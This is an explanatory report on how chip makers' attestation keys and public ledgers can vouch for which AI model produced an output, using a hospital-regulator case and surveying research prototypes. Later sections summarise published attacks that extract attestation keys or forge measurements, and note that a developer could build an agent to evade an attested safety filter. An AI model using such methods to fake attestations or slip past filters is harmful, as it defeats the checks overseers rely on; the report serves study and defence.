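# Chip Makers' Keys and Public Ledgers as Sources of Trust in AI Attestation

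## What does an attestation of an AI computation claim, and to whom?

An attestation is a signed statement about a computer's hardware and software state, meant for someone elsewhere to check. The technique comes from ordinary computer security. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the examples of a bank's server that refuses to transact with a machine, and a healthcare system that withholds patient records from one, unless it can confirm that the machine is in a good state. For AI, the statement can also include which model ran, on what hardware, when, and what it output.

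An attestation can be backed by a chip maker's keys or by a public ledger. Chip makers put secret keys into their processors, which can use them to sign reports. A public ledger is an append-only record that outsiders can inspect, and it can establish when a record existed. Interest in both comes largely from regulated fields. According to *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), healthcare, law, finance and government increasingly require proof of which model produced which output, and an ordinary server log cannot supply it because the organisation that produces the log could also alter it.

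### A reading dated 3 March 2026

Suppose a hospital buys scan readings from a supplier. The supplier says that every reading comes from model version 4.2, which the regulator has cleared and which runs in a rented data centre. Months later, the regulator asks how anyone knows where one reading, dated 3 March 2026, came from. The supplier replies that the reading "was verified".

The answer matters even if everybody is honest, because the supplier may have rolled out version 4.3 a week early, or an engineer may have pointed the service at a smaller model while the usual servers were busy. The regulator also has to allow for dishonesty, such as a supplier writing the record in June, after a complaint.

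*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a public agency scores grant proposals with a language model and an appeals board later examines one score. The proposed record contains a hash of the grant proposal as received, a hash of the cleaned-up version given to the model, a measurement of the model and scoring rubric, a timestamp and the output. The hospital would also need both input hashes if the supplier's software crops or rescales a scan before passing it to the model. As Bicakci notes, the record can show that the declared model processed the declared input but not that the model judged well, so even a perfectly attested reading can miss a tumour.

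### Hashes, signatures and sealed-off programs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one pixel of a scan changes its hash, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A regulator who holds a hash from March can therefore check whether a file presented today is the one that was hashed then. But if the hospital has deleted the scan, the regulator has nothing to compare with the hash.

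A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the exact bytes that were signed. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed those bytes, but not when they signed or whether the content is true. Anyone who steals a copy of the secret key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's.

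This helps only if the checker knows whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or device. The checker must then also establish whose key signed the certificate, and so on up a certificate chain. The chain ends at a public key that the checker already holds and has decided to accept, which Birkholz and colleagues call a trust anchor. They make the checker responsible for checking the whole path up to it, including whether anyone has revoked a certificate along the way.

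A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can attest to what the owner loaded into it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's industry paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment that provides assurance that outsiders cannot read or alter the data in use, or alter the running code. "Outsiders" can include the system administrators and the company that owns the building. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the processor keeps the program's memory encrypted and decrypts it only for work inside the TEE.

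When the host machine loads a program into the TEE, the chip hashes the contents, and that hash is the measurement. On request, the chip issues a quote, a report that contains the measurement and details such as the processor model and firmware version. The chip signs the quote with its attestation key, a secret key unique to that chip. A quote also has room for a short piece of data that the program supplies.

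### Who tells whom

The usual names for the parties come from the same RATS document, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It is informational and not a binding standard, but most writing on attestation now uses its roles.

| Role | Task | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state, such as a quote | The server in the rented data centre |
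| Endorser | Vouches that the attester's key and measuring parts are genuine | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should produce | The supplier for the model and its software, the chip maker for firmware |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against endorsements and reference values, and issues a verdict | Unsettled: the supplier, the data-centre company, the chip maker or an outside firm |
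| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The hospital in March, the regulator months later |

Birkholz and colleagues expressly let one organisation hold several of these roles. In *SoK*, a research poster on attestation, Sardar, Fossati and Frost complain that the document leaves the line between a role and the entity that fills it ambiguous. This matters to the hospital because, if the supplier provides the reference value and also runs the verifier, "verified" means that the supplier checked its own machine against a value it supplied.

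Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an aircraft's logbook with its flight recorder. The crew writes the logbook, and may write it honestly and carefully, but the flight recorder deserves a different sort of confidence because people other than the operator build and seal it, and later open it. An attestation likewise needs to be both sealed and read by someone independent of the operator. A chip maker's seal does little for a regulator if only the supplier reads the record.

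The path the evidence takes also affects whether someone can repeat the check later. In RFC 9334's passport model, the server sends its quote to the verifier, gets back a signed verdict and shows it to the hospital. In the background-check model, the server sends the quote to the hospital, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model is convenient because the hospital has to trust only one signer. But the hospital may then have only the verdict on file, and a regulator who doubts the verifier cannot repeat the check unless someone kept the quote, the certificates and the reference values used at the time.

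### Five claims inside "verified"

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an AI system until the person making it states its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but does not specify which records would settle a given claim. The supplier's "verified" does not specify this either. It could mean that the device is genuine, that it held the approved software and model 4.2, that this reading came out of them, that all this happened on 3 March, or that no record is missing. Even perfect evidence for one of these claims may not establish another.

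To check the device, the regulator verifies the signature on the quote, then follows the certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker. If both checks pass, they show that a real chip from that maker signed the quote. ANSSI points out that this alone shows only that some TEE somewhere generated the quote. The program of interest may have been running on another machine, outside any TEE.

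To check the software and the model, the verifier compares the measurement with a reference value. This check has two gaps. First, the measurement covers what the host loaded at the start, and ANSSI notes that a host can later add memory that the chip does not measure. The usual remedy is for each piece of measured code to check the next piece before running it. Model weights are large files that a program may well load late, so version 4.2 appears in the attestation only if somebody designed the system to measure it, and Sokolov observes that not all deployments measure the weights. Second, *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, points out that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is connected to something real, such as an audit. The regulator therefore needs a hash from the clearance file for version 4.2, because a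 match with one from the supplier's website shows only that the supplier is consistent.

In *VECODI*, a design for small devices, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) state that attestation certifies the software on a device but guarantees nothing about what the device then computes. They list several ways a false result could arise: someone could forge it without running the model, run the model on another device, run a different model on the right device, or pass off an incomplete run or the output of other code. *VECODI* therefore uses a proof of execution. The verifier sends a challenge, and a trusted component monitors the run and aborts it if anyone interferes. Only a completed run produces a signed token, which ties together the challenge, the code, the input and the output.

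On larger machines, designers tend to use the spare field in the quote. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the quote carries the program's measurement *m* and *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the input and *r* the response. *KNOX* (2026) also includes the model in the hash. Its signature covers H(*w*, *x*, *y*), where *w* is the weights, *x* the input and *y* the output, plus an attestation from the graphics processor that did the work. Swapping the model or the output would then break the match. However, the program inside the TEE fills in that field, and a program that put an arbitrary hash there would still get a valid quote for an invented output. The link between model and output is therefore only as reliable as the evidence about the software.

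It is hard for an attestation to show when it was signed. Birkholz and colleagues report that in many TEEs the only clock sits outside the protected area, where the TEE cannot trust it. A common solution is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the checker sends and the chip includes in the quote, so the checker knows that the chip signed after the number was sent. This works for a hospital that is connected on 3 March. It helps the regulator very little, because the regulator sent no nonce that day and would have to take somebody's word for when the hospital picked its number. A date in the signed record is no more reliable if the signer chose it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) notes that someone whose key is known to have leaked could backdate a record to before the leak, so its proposed protocol relies on the time at which a separate public log received the record.

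Sokolov ran a small test showing that these failures can occur separately. It used a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores measurements and signs quotes. With the right model and a fresh nonce, the quote passed. With a changed model measurement, the signature was still valid, but the measurement didn't match the reference value. An old quote failed the nonce check, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine quote failed the binding check. The emulator proves nothing about real hardware, and the test used a stand-in number instead of a measured model, but it shows that a single pass result cannot represent all of these checks.

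The remaining claim is that no record is missing, and the checks described so far cannot test it. Suppose the supplier ran the scan three times and filed only the most favorable reading. Every check would still pass. Auditors have long distinguished occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded), and Zhao uses this distinction in a short proof. Two histories can leave identical logs even if every action in the first followed the rules and the operator in the second broke a rule once and left that action out. Anyone who reads only the operator's log must reach the same verdict on both, so no sound method can conclude from that log that the rules were kept. Signatures and hash chains, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, do not help because they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with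 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that an agent's own software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Checking that the supplier's records are complete therefore requires a second record that the supplier does not write. The hospital happens to have one, its own list of the scans it sent, and can match it against the supplier's records in both directions. That would expose a scan without a reading, but not the two extra runs, whose results never left the data centre.

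### Where the checking stops

The regulator checks that the reading matches the hash in the quote, that the attestation key fits the signature, and that the chip maker's certificate covers the key. The last certificate rests on a public key that the regulator simply accepts. This public key is a root of trust, meaning a key, device or institution that people trust without checking and on which every later check depends. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes *roots of trust* as a "starting point that is implicitly trusted." The ISO/IEC definition, listed under *root of trust* in an Estonian glossary, describes a component that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour.

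Both definitions refer to components, but an institution can serve the same role. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for attesting the traffic of hosted language models, acknowledges that if a verifier trusts the wrong issuer, the attestation proves only that this issuer signed it, and treats this limit as unavoidable. The hospital's "verified" may also depend on several roots at once. The chip maker vouches for the device, whoever approved the reference value vouches for version 4.2, and the date depends on somebody's clock.

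The first of three arrangements uses only the chip maker's keys. The supplier gives the regulator a quote bound to the reading, and the regulator's confidence in the hardware depends on its trust in the chip maker.

Without a chip's signature, a supplier can still place a hash of its record on a public ledger, which is called anchoring, and later show that the record existed by a certain time. Readers must still trust whoever wrote the record about what it contains on version 4.2. Someone other than the supplier can write it. In Figuera's design, the outside services that an AI agent calls sign receipts for what they observed and publish them on a transparency log, a ledger built so that outsiders can detect altered or hidden entries. A hospital could similarly sign for each reading it receives, though it could not see which model produced it.

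In the combined arrangement, the chip signs a quote that covers the reading, and the supplier puts the quote's hash on the ledger the same day. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* sketches a similar design, which keeps a hardware-signed certificate for every output in an append-only, hash-linked store, although such a store counts as a public ledger only if outsiders can inspect it. The chip maker is then responsible for the hardware, and the ledger's keepers are responsible for the date. If someone forges the quote with a stolen chip key, the ledger will still hold the forged quote's hash with a reliable date.

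## How do a chip maker's keys vouch for a computation?

Suppose the server that produced the reading of 3 March has an Intel or AMD main processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU). Large models run very slowly without a GPU. NVIDIA's protected mode requires a TEE on the main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, so the regulator must check two chains of keys. TDX and SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer in which a data centre runs one customer's software.

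### From the factory to the signature

Each Intel processor leaves the factory with two secret root keys burned into fuses, tiny components that nobody can reset once Intel has set them. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021), by Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel, describes how the chip uses one of these, the Provisioning Root Key, to derive a signing key called the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel publishes a certificate for the public half of the PCK. The paper covers SGX, an older TEE that protects single programs, but Intel now supports this kind of attestation on all its TDX products.

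According to Intel's documentation, an Intel program called the Quoting Enclave generates the attestation key that signs quotes, and another Intel program uses the PCK to certify that key. When software in a TDX virtual machine asks for a quote, the processor's TDX module produces a report with the measurements, and the Quoting Enclave signs it with the attestation key. A checker traces the attestation key back to the PCK, and the PCK back to Intel's root certificate.

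AMD processors sign the quote directly with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), without the intermediate program. enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI*, a software vendor's guide, explains that the processor derives this key by combining secrets unique to the chip with its firmware version. An AMD signing key certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a wiki page, notes that a verifier can download all of these certificates from AMD.

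Alternatively, a cloud company can request certificates and key material from AMD and load the key into its processors, as described in AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023). The certificate then identifies the cloud company rather than a particular chip.

NVIDIA publishes less about its chain. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100 GPU by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. NVIDIA burns a Device Identity Key into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the new key. Three more certificates link that one to NVIDIA's root. The driver software supplies those three, and a tampered driver could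 supply a false root, so the verifier substitutes its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate before checking the chain.

All three makers build the firmware version into the key. An AMD chip can compute the VCEK for its current firmware version or an older one, but not a newer one. Intel numbers its security updates, and microcode (the processor's lowest-level code) can't access the keys for updates numbered higher than its own. A data centre that skips an update therefore can't produce a quote for the updated version, unless somebody has extracted the chip's secrets.

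### From the signature to a verdict

Besides checking the signature, the verifier must find out whether the maker has revoked any certificate in the chain. Intel publishes revocation lists and firmware data that a data centre can store locally, which Intel's guide presents as a way to check quotes without contacting Intel each time. Intel can also act earlier, by refusing to register a new multi-processor server if its registration service finds a revoked processor in it. The server can still run protected programs but cannot attest to them. For NVIDIA's GPUs, Gu and colleagues observed the verifier sending an NVIDIA service a separate request for the status of each certificate.

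An H100 report has room for 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, plus a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier then uses those identifiers to fetch signed lists of approved measurements, called reference values, from NVIDIA, checks the signatures, and compares the records one by one. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails verification. These checks don't cover model 4.2, because the GPU's report describes the state of the GPU. Evidence about the model has to come from the main processor's quote.

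The two sets of evidence must therefore be joined properly, or a supplier could present a valid quote from one machine and a valid GPU report from another. According to Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a verifier needs to know both that the GPU is trustworthy and that this processor actually used it. On the H100, software inside the protected virtual machine checks the GPU's report and negotiates secret session keys with the GPU to protect the data passing between them. An outsider relies on the main processor's quote to show that the virtual machine contained software that performs these checks.

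NVIDIA's verification service takes the GPU's report bundled with the measurements from the Intel or AMD TEE. *PAL\*M* (2026), a research design for large generative models, goes further and includes the GPU evidence in the measurements that a TDX quote covers. A regulator would then have one Intel-signed quote for the whole computation, but would still need NVIDIA's certificates to check it.

In practice, the model's owner is often the one who acts on the attestation result. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a setup in which the model arrives encrypted and a key service releases the decryption key only after the machine passes attestation. This protects the owner's weights from the data-centre company. It does little for a regulator who investigates months later, unless somebody saved the evidence from that start-up check.

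### What the maker must do honestly

The chip maker's first duty is to generate unpredictable keys and certify only those that belong to real chips. Outsiders can't observe either step. If a maker certified a key that belonged to no real chip, software could use it to imitate a genuine processor, and the resulting quotes would pass every check described so far.

The maker must also guard any keys it keeps. Johnson and colleagues state that Intel stores a copy of each Provisioning Root Key and uses it to derive the chip's PCK and issue the certificate. But Intel says in a support article reviewed in 2024 that it removes all traces of the other fused key, the Root Seal Key, from its systems after burning it into the chip. Programs use keys derived from the Root Seal Key to protect stored data.

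Servers with several processors use a different method with much the same result. Their processors generate shared platform keys at random when someone first assembles and starts the machine, then send them, encrypted, to Intel's registration service, which decrypts them because it needs them to issue certificates. Intel says the platform key alone cannot unlock data that a protected program has stored.

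This retention probably matters more because the keys could be stolen than because Intel could misuse them. Intel could certify a false chip identity without any stored key. A thief with the stored keys, however, could in principle derive the PCK of a real chip that Intel had already certified. This would create no new certificate, so others would have little to notice.

AMD's practice is less clear. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) lets customers fetch certificates in advance for new firmware versions. AMD could hardly certify the public keys in those certificates without being able to compute them, so it presumably keeps either the chip's secret or something derived from it. NVIDIA says the GPU's fused signing key is "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". That describes the finished GPU and leaves open whether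 a copy remained at the factory.

NVIDIA also controls the GPU's firmware. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and most of it is closed. Gu and colleagues could not settle which of two internal processors produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk named one and NVIDIA's patents named the other. They also read the H100's control registers from the untrusted host and found 1,042 fields that still returned non-zero values in protected mode. These fields may well be harmless, and a data centre needs some registers to manage the GPU, but the researchers had no public documentation to check them against.

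The maker decides which firmware versions count as safe. When someone discovers a flaw, the maker chooses when to publish a fix and when to stop accepting the old firmware, which might be later than a cautious regulator would choose. NVIDIA also offers to run the verifier. A hospital that accepts the offer relies on one company to make the keys, write the firmware, list the approved measurements and issue the verdict. It can choose a different verifier, but that verifier will still depend on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

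### Tying one reading to one quote

Everything up to this point concerns a machine. To connect the machine with the reading of 3 March, the program in the TEE uses the quote's spare data field. Let *n* be a nonce from the checker, *M* the model file, *x* the scan and *y* the reading. The program can compute

*d* = H(*n* ‖ H(*M*) ‖ H(*x*) ‖ H(*y*)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". It hands *d* to the chip, which puts it in the quote and signs the quote without interpreting the field. The checker, who has the nonce, the scan, the reading and the approved hash of version 4.2, computes *d* again and compares.

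Each part prevents a different substitution. Without *n*, the supplier could answer today's request with last month's quote for the same scan and reading. Without H(*x*), it could attach one patient's reading to another patient's scan. The model hash is useful only if the measured program computes it from the weights it loads. A careless program could copy the hash from a configuration file and then run different weights.

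Sokolov's test with an emulated security chip used this kind of binding. The program combined the hash of an AI agent's recorded outcome with a fresh nonce and had the chip sign the result, while a separate register held the stand-in number for the model. Each failure produced a different response:

| Case | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | Nothing | "Attested" |
| Swapped model | A different number in the model's register | "Contested": good signature, wrong measurement |
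| Replay | The first quote, offered in answer to a new nonce | "Expired" |
| Forged outcome | A false outcome, offered with the first quote | Rejected before any verdict |

The separate verdicts are useful because a regulator would react differently to a stale quote than to a swapped model. But the test's stand-in verifier checked signatures, nonces and measurements without following a certificate chain, so nothing in the test corresponded to the factory keys of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Sokolov also invented the agent's record and did not test a lapsed certificate.

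Producing a fresh quote for every reading takes time, so programs commonly use a shortcut. The program generates its own pair of keys at start-up, places the public key in a single quote, and signs each later reading with the secret key. The regulator uses the public key to check the signature on the reading, and confirms that the same key appears in the quote. But the quote then describes the machine at start-up, perhaps weeks before 3 March, and anyone who extracts the program's secret key in the meantime can sign readings that no model produced.

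### What researchers have attested so far

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel's SGX to attest to several stages of a model's life. A Python script inside the TEE carries out a task and measures its inputs and outputs. Separate versions of the script report the make-up of a dataset (such as the ratio of men to women), train a model, test it, and run it on a single input. The verifier keeps a list of which properties each script can be used to prove, so a valid quote from the dataset script cannot support a claim about accuracy.

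A verifier can learn more by combining attestations. One might link the hash of model 4.2 to its accuracy on a set of test scans, and another might link the same hash to the hospital's scan and its reading. Together they show that the reading came from a model with that accuracy on the test scans. Somebody still has to vouch for the test scans, so Duddu and colleagues name two roots of trust, the chip maker and an outside certifier of datasets.

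The relative slowdown from attestation depends on how long the underlying task takes. *Laminator* reports that attestation added at most 0.32% to training time and 0.35% to testing time, but between 39% and 3,955% to the time for a single prediction. The models were small, the largest with about 15 million parameters, and a prediction took so little time that producing the quote could take much longer. With the start-up key described above, the extra time fell to between 0.17% and 1.17%.

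For language models such as Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, *PAL\*M* added 43% to 64% overhead when it attested to each response separately, and 4% to 11% when it attested to a whole session. The system ran on one processor and one GPU, and Asokan acknowledges that its guarantees become uncertain if someone attacks the program while it runs.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address the case where a supplier will not reveal its model and an auditor will not reveal its test questions. Each side checks the TEE's attestation before sending its material encrypted. The TEE runs the test and issues an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. It publishes this attestation on a transparency log. When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE loads the model, stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one, and returns the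 answer with an attestation that also covers the score. For the hospital, this would link a reading to the audit that version 4.2 had passed.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors, without a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), against $2.61 on similar processors without the TEE and $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. By these figures, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, which matches the unprotected processors instead. The prototype was also about a hundred times slower than the GPU. Most of the overhead came from not using a GPU, and the researchers expected a production version on protected GPUs to reduce it to as little as five times.

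A safety filter is a smaller thing to attest to than a whole model. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, the TEE measures an open-source program that contains the filter and passes every message to and from the developer's private agent. The developer loads the agent after this measurement, so the agent isn't measured and stays secret. The researchers altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the response in 100, and verification caught every change. The TEE slowed the filter and the responses by 25% to 38%, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. Renting a big enough machine cost 18.5 times as much as renting a basic one, but the basic one cost only about one cent an hour.

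In that test, outside companies ran the language models, and the measured program contacted them over the internet. The attestation could therefore show which service the program called, but not which weights produced the answer. This system and Attestable Audits both ran on Nitro Enclaves, the TEE of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The final certificate there belongs to AWS, which takes the place of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA in the chains described above. The experiments test the protocols well enough but provide little evidence about the chip makers' keys.

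### The price of protection on current GPUs

A large model running inside a TEE can now use a GPU. NVIDIA ran Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on a server with its B300 GPUs and Intel TDX, and compared performance with the protected mode on and off. With inputs of 1,024 tokens, protection cut the output per GPU by 2.0% to 7.5%, depending on how many requests the server handled at once. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, the loss was 1.0% to 3.6%.

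The loss comes mainly from encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU and from the extra delay each time the processor hands the GPU a piece of work. With larger pieces of work, that delay takes up a smaller share of the total time. NVIDIA was testing its own product with serving software that developers had adapted to the protected mode, so a hospital's supplier with older software might lose more. Gu and colleagues could use only one H100 at a time in their tests, but NVIDIA's B200 and B300 servers now support protection across as many as eight GPUs working together.

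These percentages cover running in the protected mode, typically with one attestation at start-up, and exclude a separate quote for every reading. A supplier who produced a quote for each reading would have overhead closer to the PAL\*M figures. The supplier could instead use a start-up key, which is linked less strongly to the moment of the reading.

### What a valid quote leaves open

If every certificate, measurement and hash in the hospital's case checks out, the regulator has identified the software but still doesn't know whether it is any good. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues conclude that users can't close this gap by reviewing all the code themselves, because reviewers miss serious flaws for years and cloud services often change every week. Model weights are even harder to review. An expert can at least read source code, but nobody can look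 through billions of numbers and say how version 4.2 will handle an unusual scan.

Attaching a test score helps, but the score only measures performance on the test questions, and the tested model may differ slightly from the one in service. Schnabl and colleagues allow a supplier to audit a compressed copy and then deploy the full model, with an attestation that proves the copy came from the original but not that the two behave alike. In their tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although other settings also differed between the runs.

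In the filter experiment, one of the two filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test data. A user could therefore have valid proof that the filter ran on a response it should have blocked. And because the filter's code must be public for the proof to work, a dishonest developer can study it and build an agent that evades it. The researchers warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

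A final difficulty is that many language models choose among likely next words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same input. Sokolov points out that an outsider therefore cannot expect to reproduce the recorded output by rerunning the model. The quote shows that the supplier's machine, while in an approved state, bound this reading to this scan, but not that version 4.2 would give the same reading again.

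## When does a chip maker's guarantee stop holding?

When the regulator checks the reading of 3 March, it assumes that only the chip can use its attestation key, that the measurement in the quote is true, and that the quote came from the machine that handled the scan. Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, researchers showed that each assumption can fail. Some of these failures broke the chip makers' promises. The others, which the promises never covered, are harder to repair.

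### What the makers promise and exclude

Intel designed TDX to protect a virtual machine from the server that runs it. Google's security review of TDX lists the attackers that the design is meant to withstand, including the hypervisor (the software that manages a server's virtual machines), the operating system and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine). AMD makes a similar promise for SEV-SNP. According to *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), an AMD customer still has to trust the hardware, its microcode, the firmware of AMD's security processor and the customer's own virtual machine. The quote should therefore be sound even if a data-centre company controls all the ordinary software on the server.

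Intel does not guarantee availability, because a host can always refuse to run a virtual machine. It also excludes side channels, which are leaks through the timing or use of parts that several programs share. *TDXRay* (2026), by researchers from UC San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google, demonstrated such a leak. The researchers reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word, according to *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Intel replied in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent such leaks by following Intel's guidance. For the hospital, these leaks threaten the patient's privacy more than the truth of the quote.

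The most important exclusion from a chip maker's guarantee, for attestation, is physical access. Intel wrote in an advisory on WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks from autumn 2025, that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access to the hardware, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel added that it had said so in 2021, in the paper by Johnson and colleagues that also describes its provisioning keys. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

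### What the researchers broke

Losing an attestation key does the most damage, because whoever has it can sign any measurement. The WireTap researchers used physical access to an older generation of Intel server to extract its SGX attestation keys, and Intel called the attack out of scope. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to newer servers, again with physical access, and Intel kept the same position in its own *TEE.fail* (2025). The equipment cost under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that some of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status.

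*TEE.fail* also extracted cryptographic keys from AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's attestation keys are particularly exposed because SGX and TDX keep them in main memory, as *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes. But an attacker may not need the attestation key, because the start-up key a program uses to sign its readings is enough to fake them. That key sits in the virtual machine's memory on both makers' chips.

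Two attacks reported in 2026 made a genuine chip sign a false statement by corrupting the measurement, without exposing the attestation key. Schlüter and colleagues forged AMD attestation reports using control of the server's software but no physical access, and AMD issued firmware fixes. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) obtained a valid Intel TDX report with a forged measurement, using brief physical access to the server and control of its software. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, Intel and AMD both placed DDRop outside their threat models, and its effect on AMD's chips is more limited.

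These two findings look alike to a regulator, since in both cases every signature is valid and the measurement matches the approved one. But Fabricked contradicts AMD's assurance that customers need not trust the start-up firmware, because Schlüter and colleagues needed to control only that firmware and the hypervisor. DDRop, by contrast, required physical access to the machine.

The remaining findings concern attested TLS. TLS encrypts ordinary web traffic, and attested TLS adds a quote so that a client can tell whether its connection ends inside an approved TEE. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that an attacker could redirect such a connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven ways of tying the quote to a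 connection during its set-up and proved that all seven allow relay attacks, in which the client accepts a quote from a different machine than the one it is talking to.

Researchers disagree about whether a relay attack requires physical access. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues say it doesn't. Sakurai replies that against the sturdier designs, the attacker first needs a secret key to leak from the TEE, and argues that in practice this takes a physical attack. Sardar's group also assumes a leaked key in its analysis, but lists other ways an attacker could learn the key, such as through poor random numbers or defective software. Sakurai assumes these don't occur, so his argument depends on the software inside the TEE being sound.

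The chip makers bear little responsibility for this flaw, because it lies in how software uses the quote. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) stresses that the hardware root of trust still holds and recommends attesting a machine first, then giving it a secret to open the connection with. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product built that way, but Sardar's group also wants attestation moved out of the set-up phase. One vendor, Privasys, made that change in September 2026, but that month the researchers still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system vulnerable.

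A diverted connection could send a hospital patient's scan to the wrong machine. The diversion does less harm to the regulator's later check if the quote covers the hashes of the scan, the model and the reading, because the quote then links the three regardless of the connection. If the supplier attested only to the session, the regulator would not have that link.

### How far one leaked key reaches

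A thief with one chip's attestation key can sign quotes on any computer, for any measurement. The WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said their result lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". A verifier that follows the certificates up to Intel will find nothing wrong, and neither will a program on a public ledger that checks quotes automatically.

Ordinary attestation checks only that a genuine chip signed the quote. The thief can therefore use a key from any genuine chip, including one in a server the thief bought, without entering the data centre that serves the hospital. This makes a dishonest supplier a more plausible attacker than a burglar. With the key from a single Intel server, a supplier could run a cheaper model on unprotected machines and attach quotes for version 4.2 to all of its readings.

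Sakurai points out that the maker's certificates tie even a stolen key to a unique chip identifier, so a verifier with a list of acceptable chips could refuse all others. The list has to come from somebody who knows where the chips are, and Sakurai proposes that the organisation in charge of the machines sign it, which is a form of custody endorsement. Without such a list, the security of even a well-guarded data centre depends on how well every other chip that the verifier would accept is guarded.

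Attested TLS has the same weakness. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura warn that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could endanger all attested TLS connections, because the client checks which software is running at the other end but not whose server it is.

GPU attestation can fail this way too, even if NVIDIA's own keys stay secret. An outsider has only the main processor's quote as evidence that anything checked the GPU's report, so someone who can forge that quote can claim a check that never took place. TEE.fail reports that extracted attestation keys let an attacker run AI workloads with no TEE protection. A real GPU may still have signed an accurate report about itself, but the regulator can no longer tell whether that GPU did the work.

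NVIDIA could not fix this by revoking its own certificates, because the leaked keys would not be NVIDIA's. Intel or AMD would have to fix it. A hospital that buys a protected GPU therefore also depends on how quickly that company responds to a leak.

### Patching a firmware flaw

Recovery works best when the flaw is in firmware. The maker writes a fix and gives it a higher version number, the data centre installs it, and verifiers raise the lowest version they accept. Because the chip's keys depend on the firmware version, a server with the old firmware cannot pass as an updated one.

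Fabricked followed this course. Schlüter and colleagues reported it in August 2025, and AMD released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December. In April 2026, AMD published an advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), that lists the minimum version a verifier should demand for each processor.

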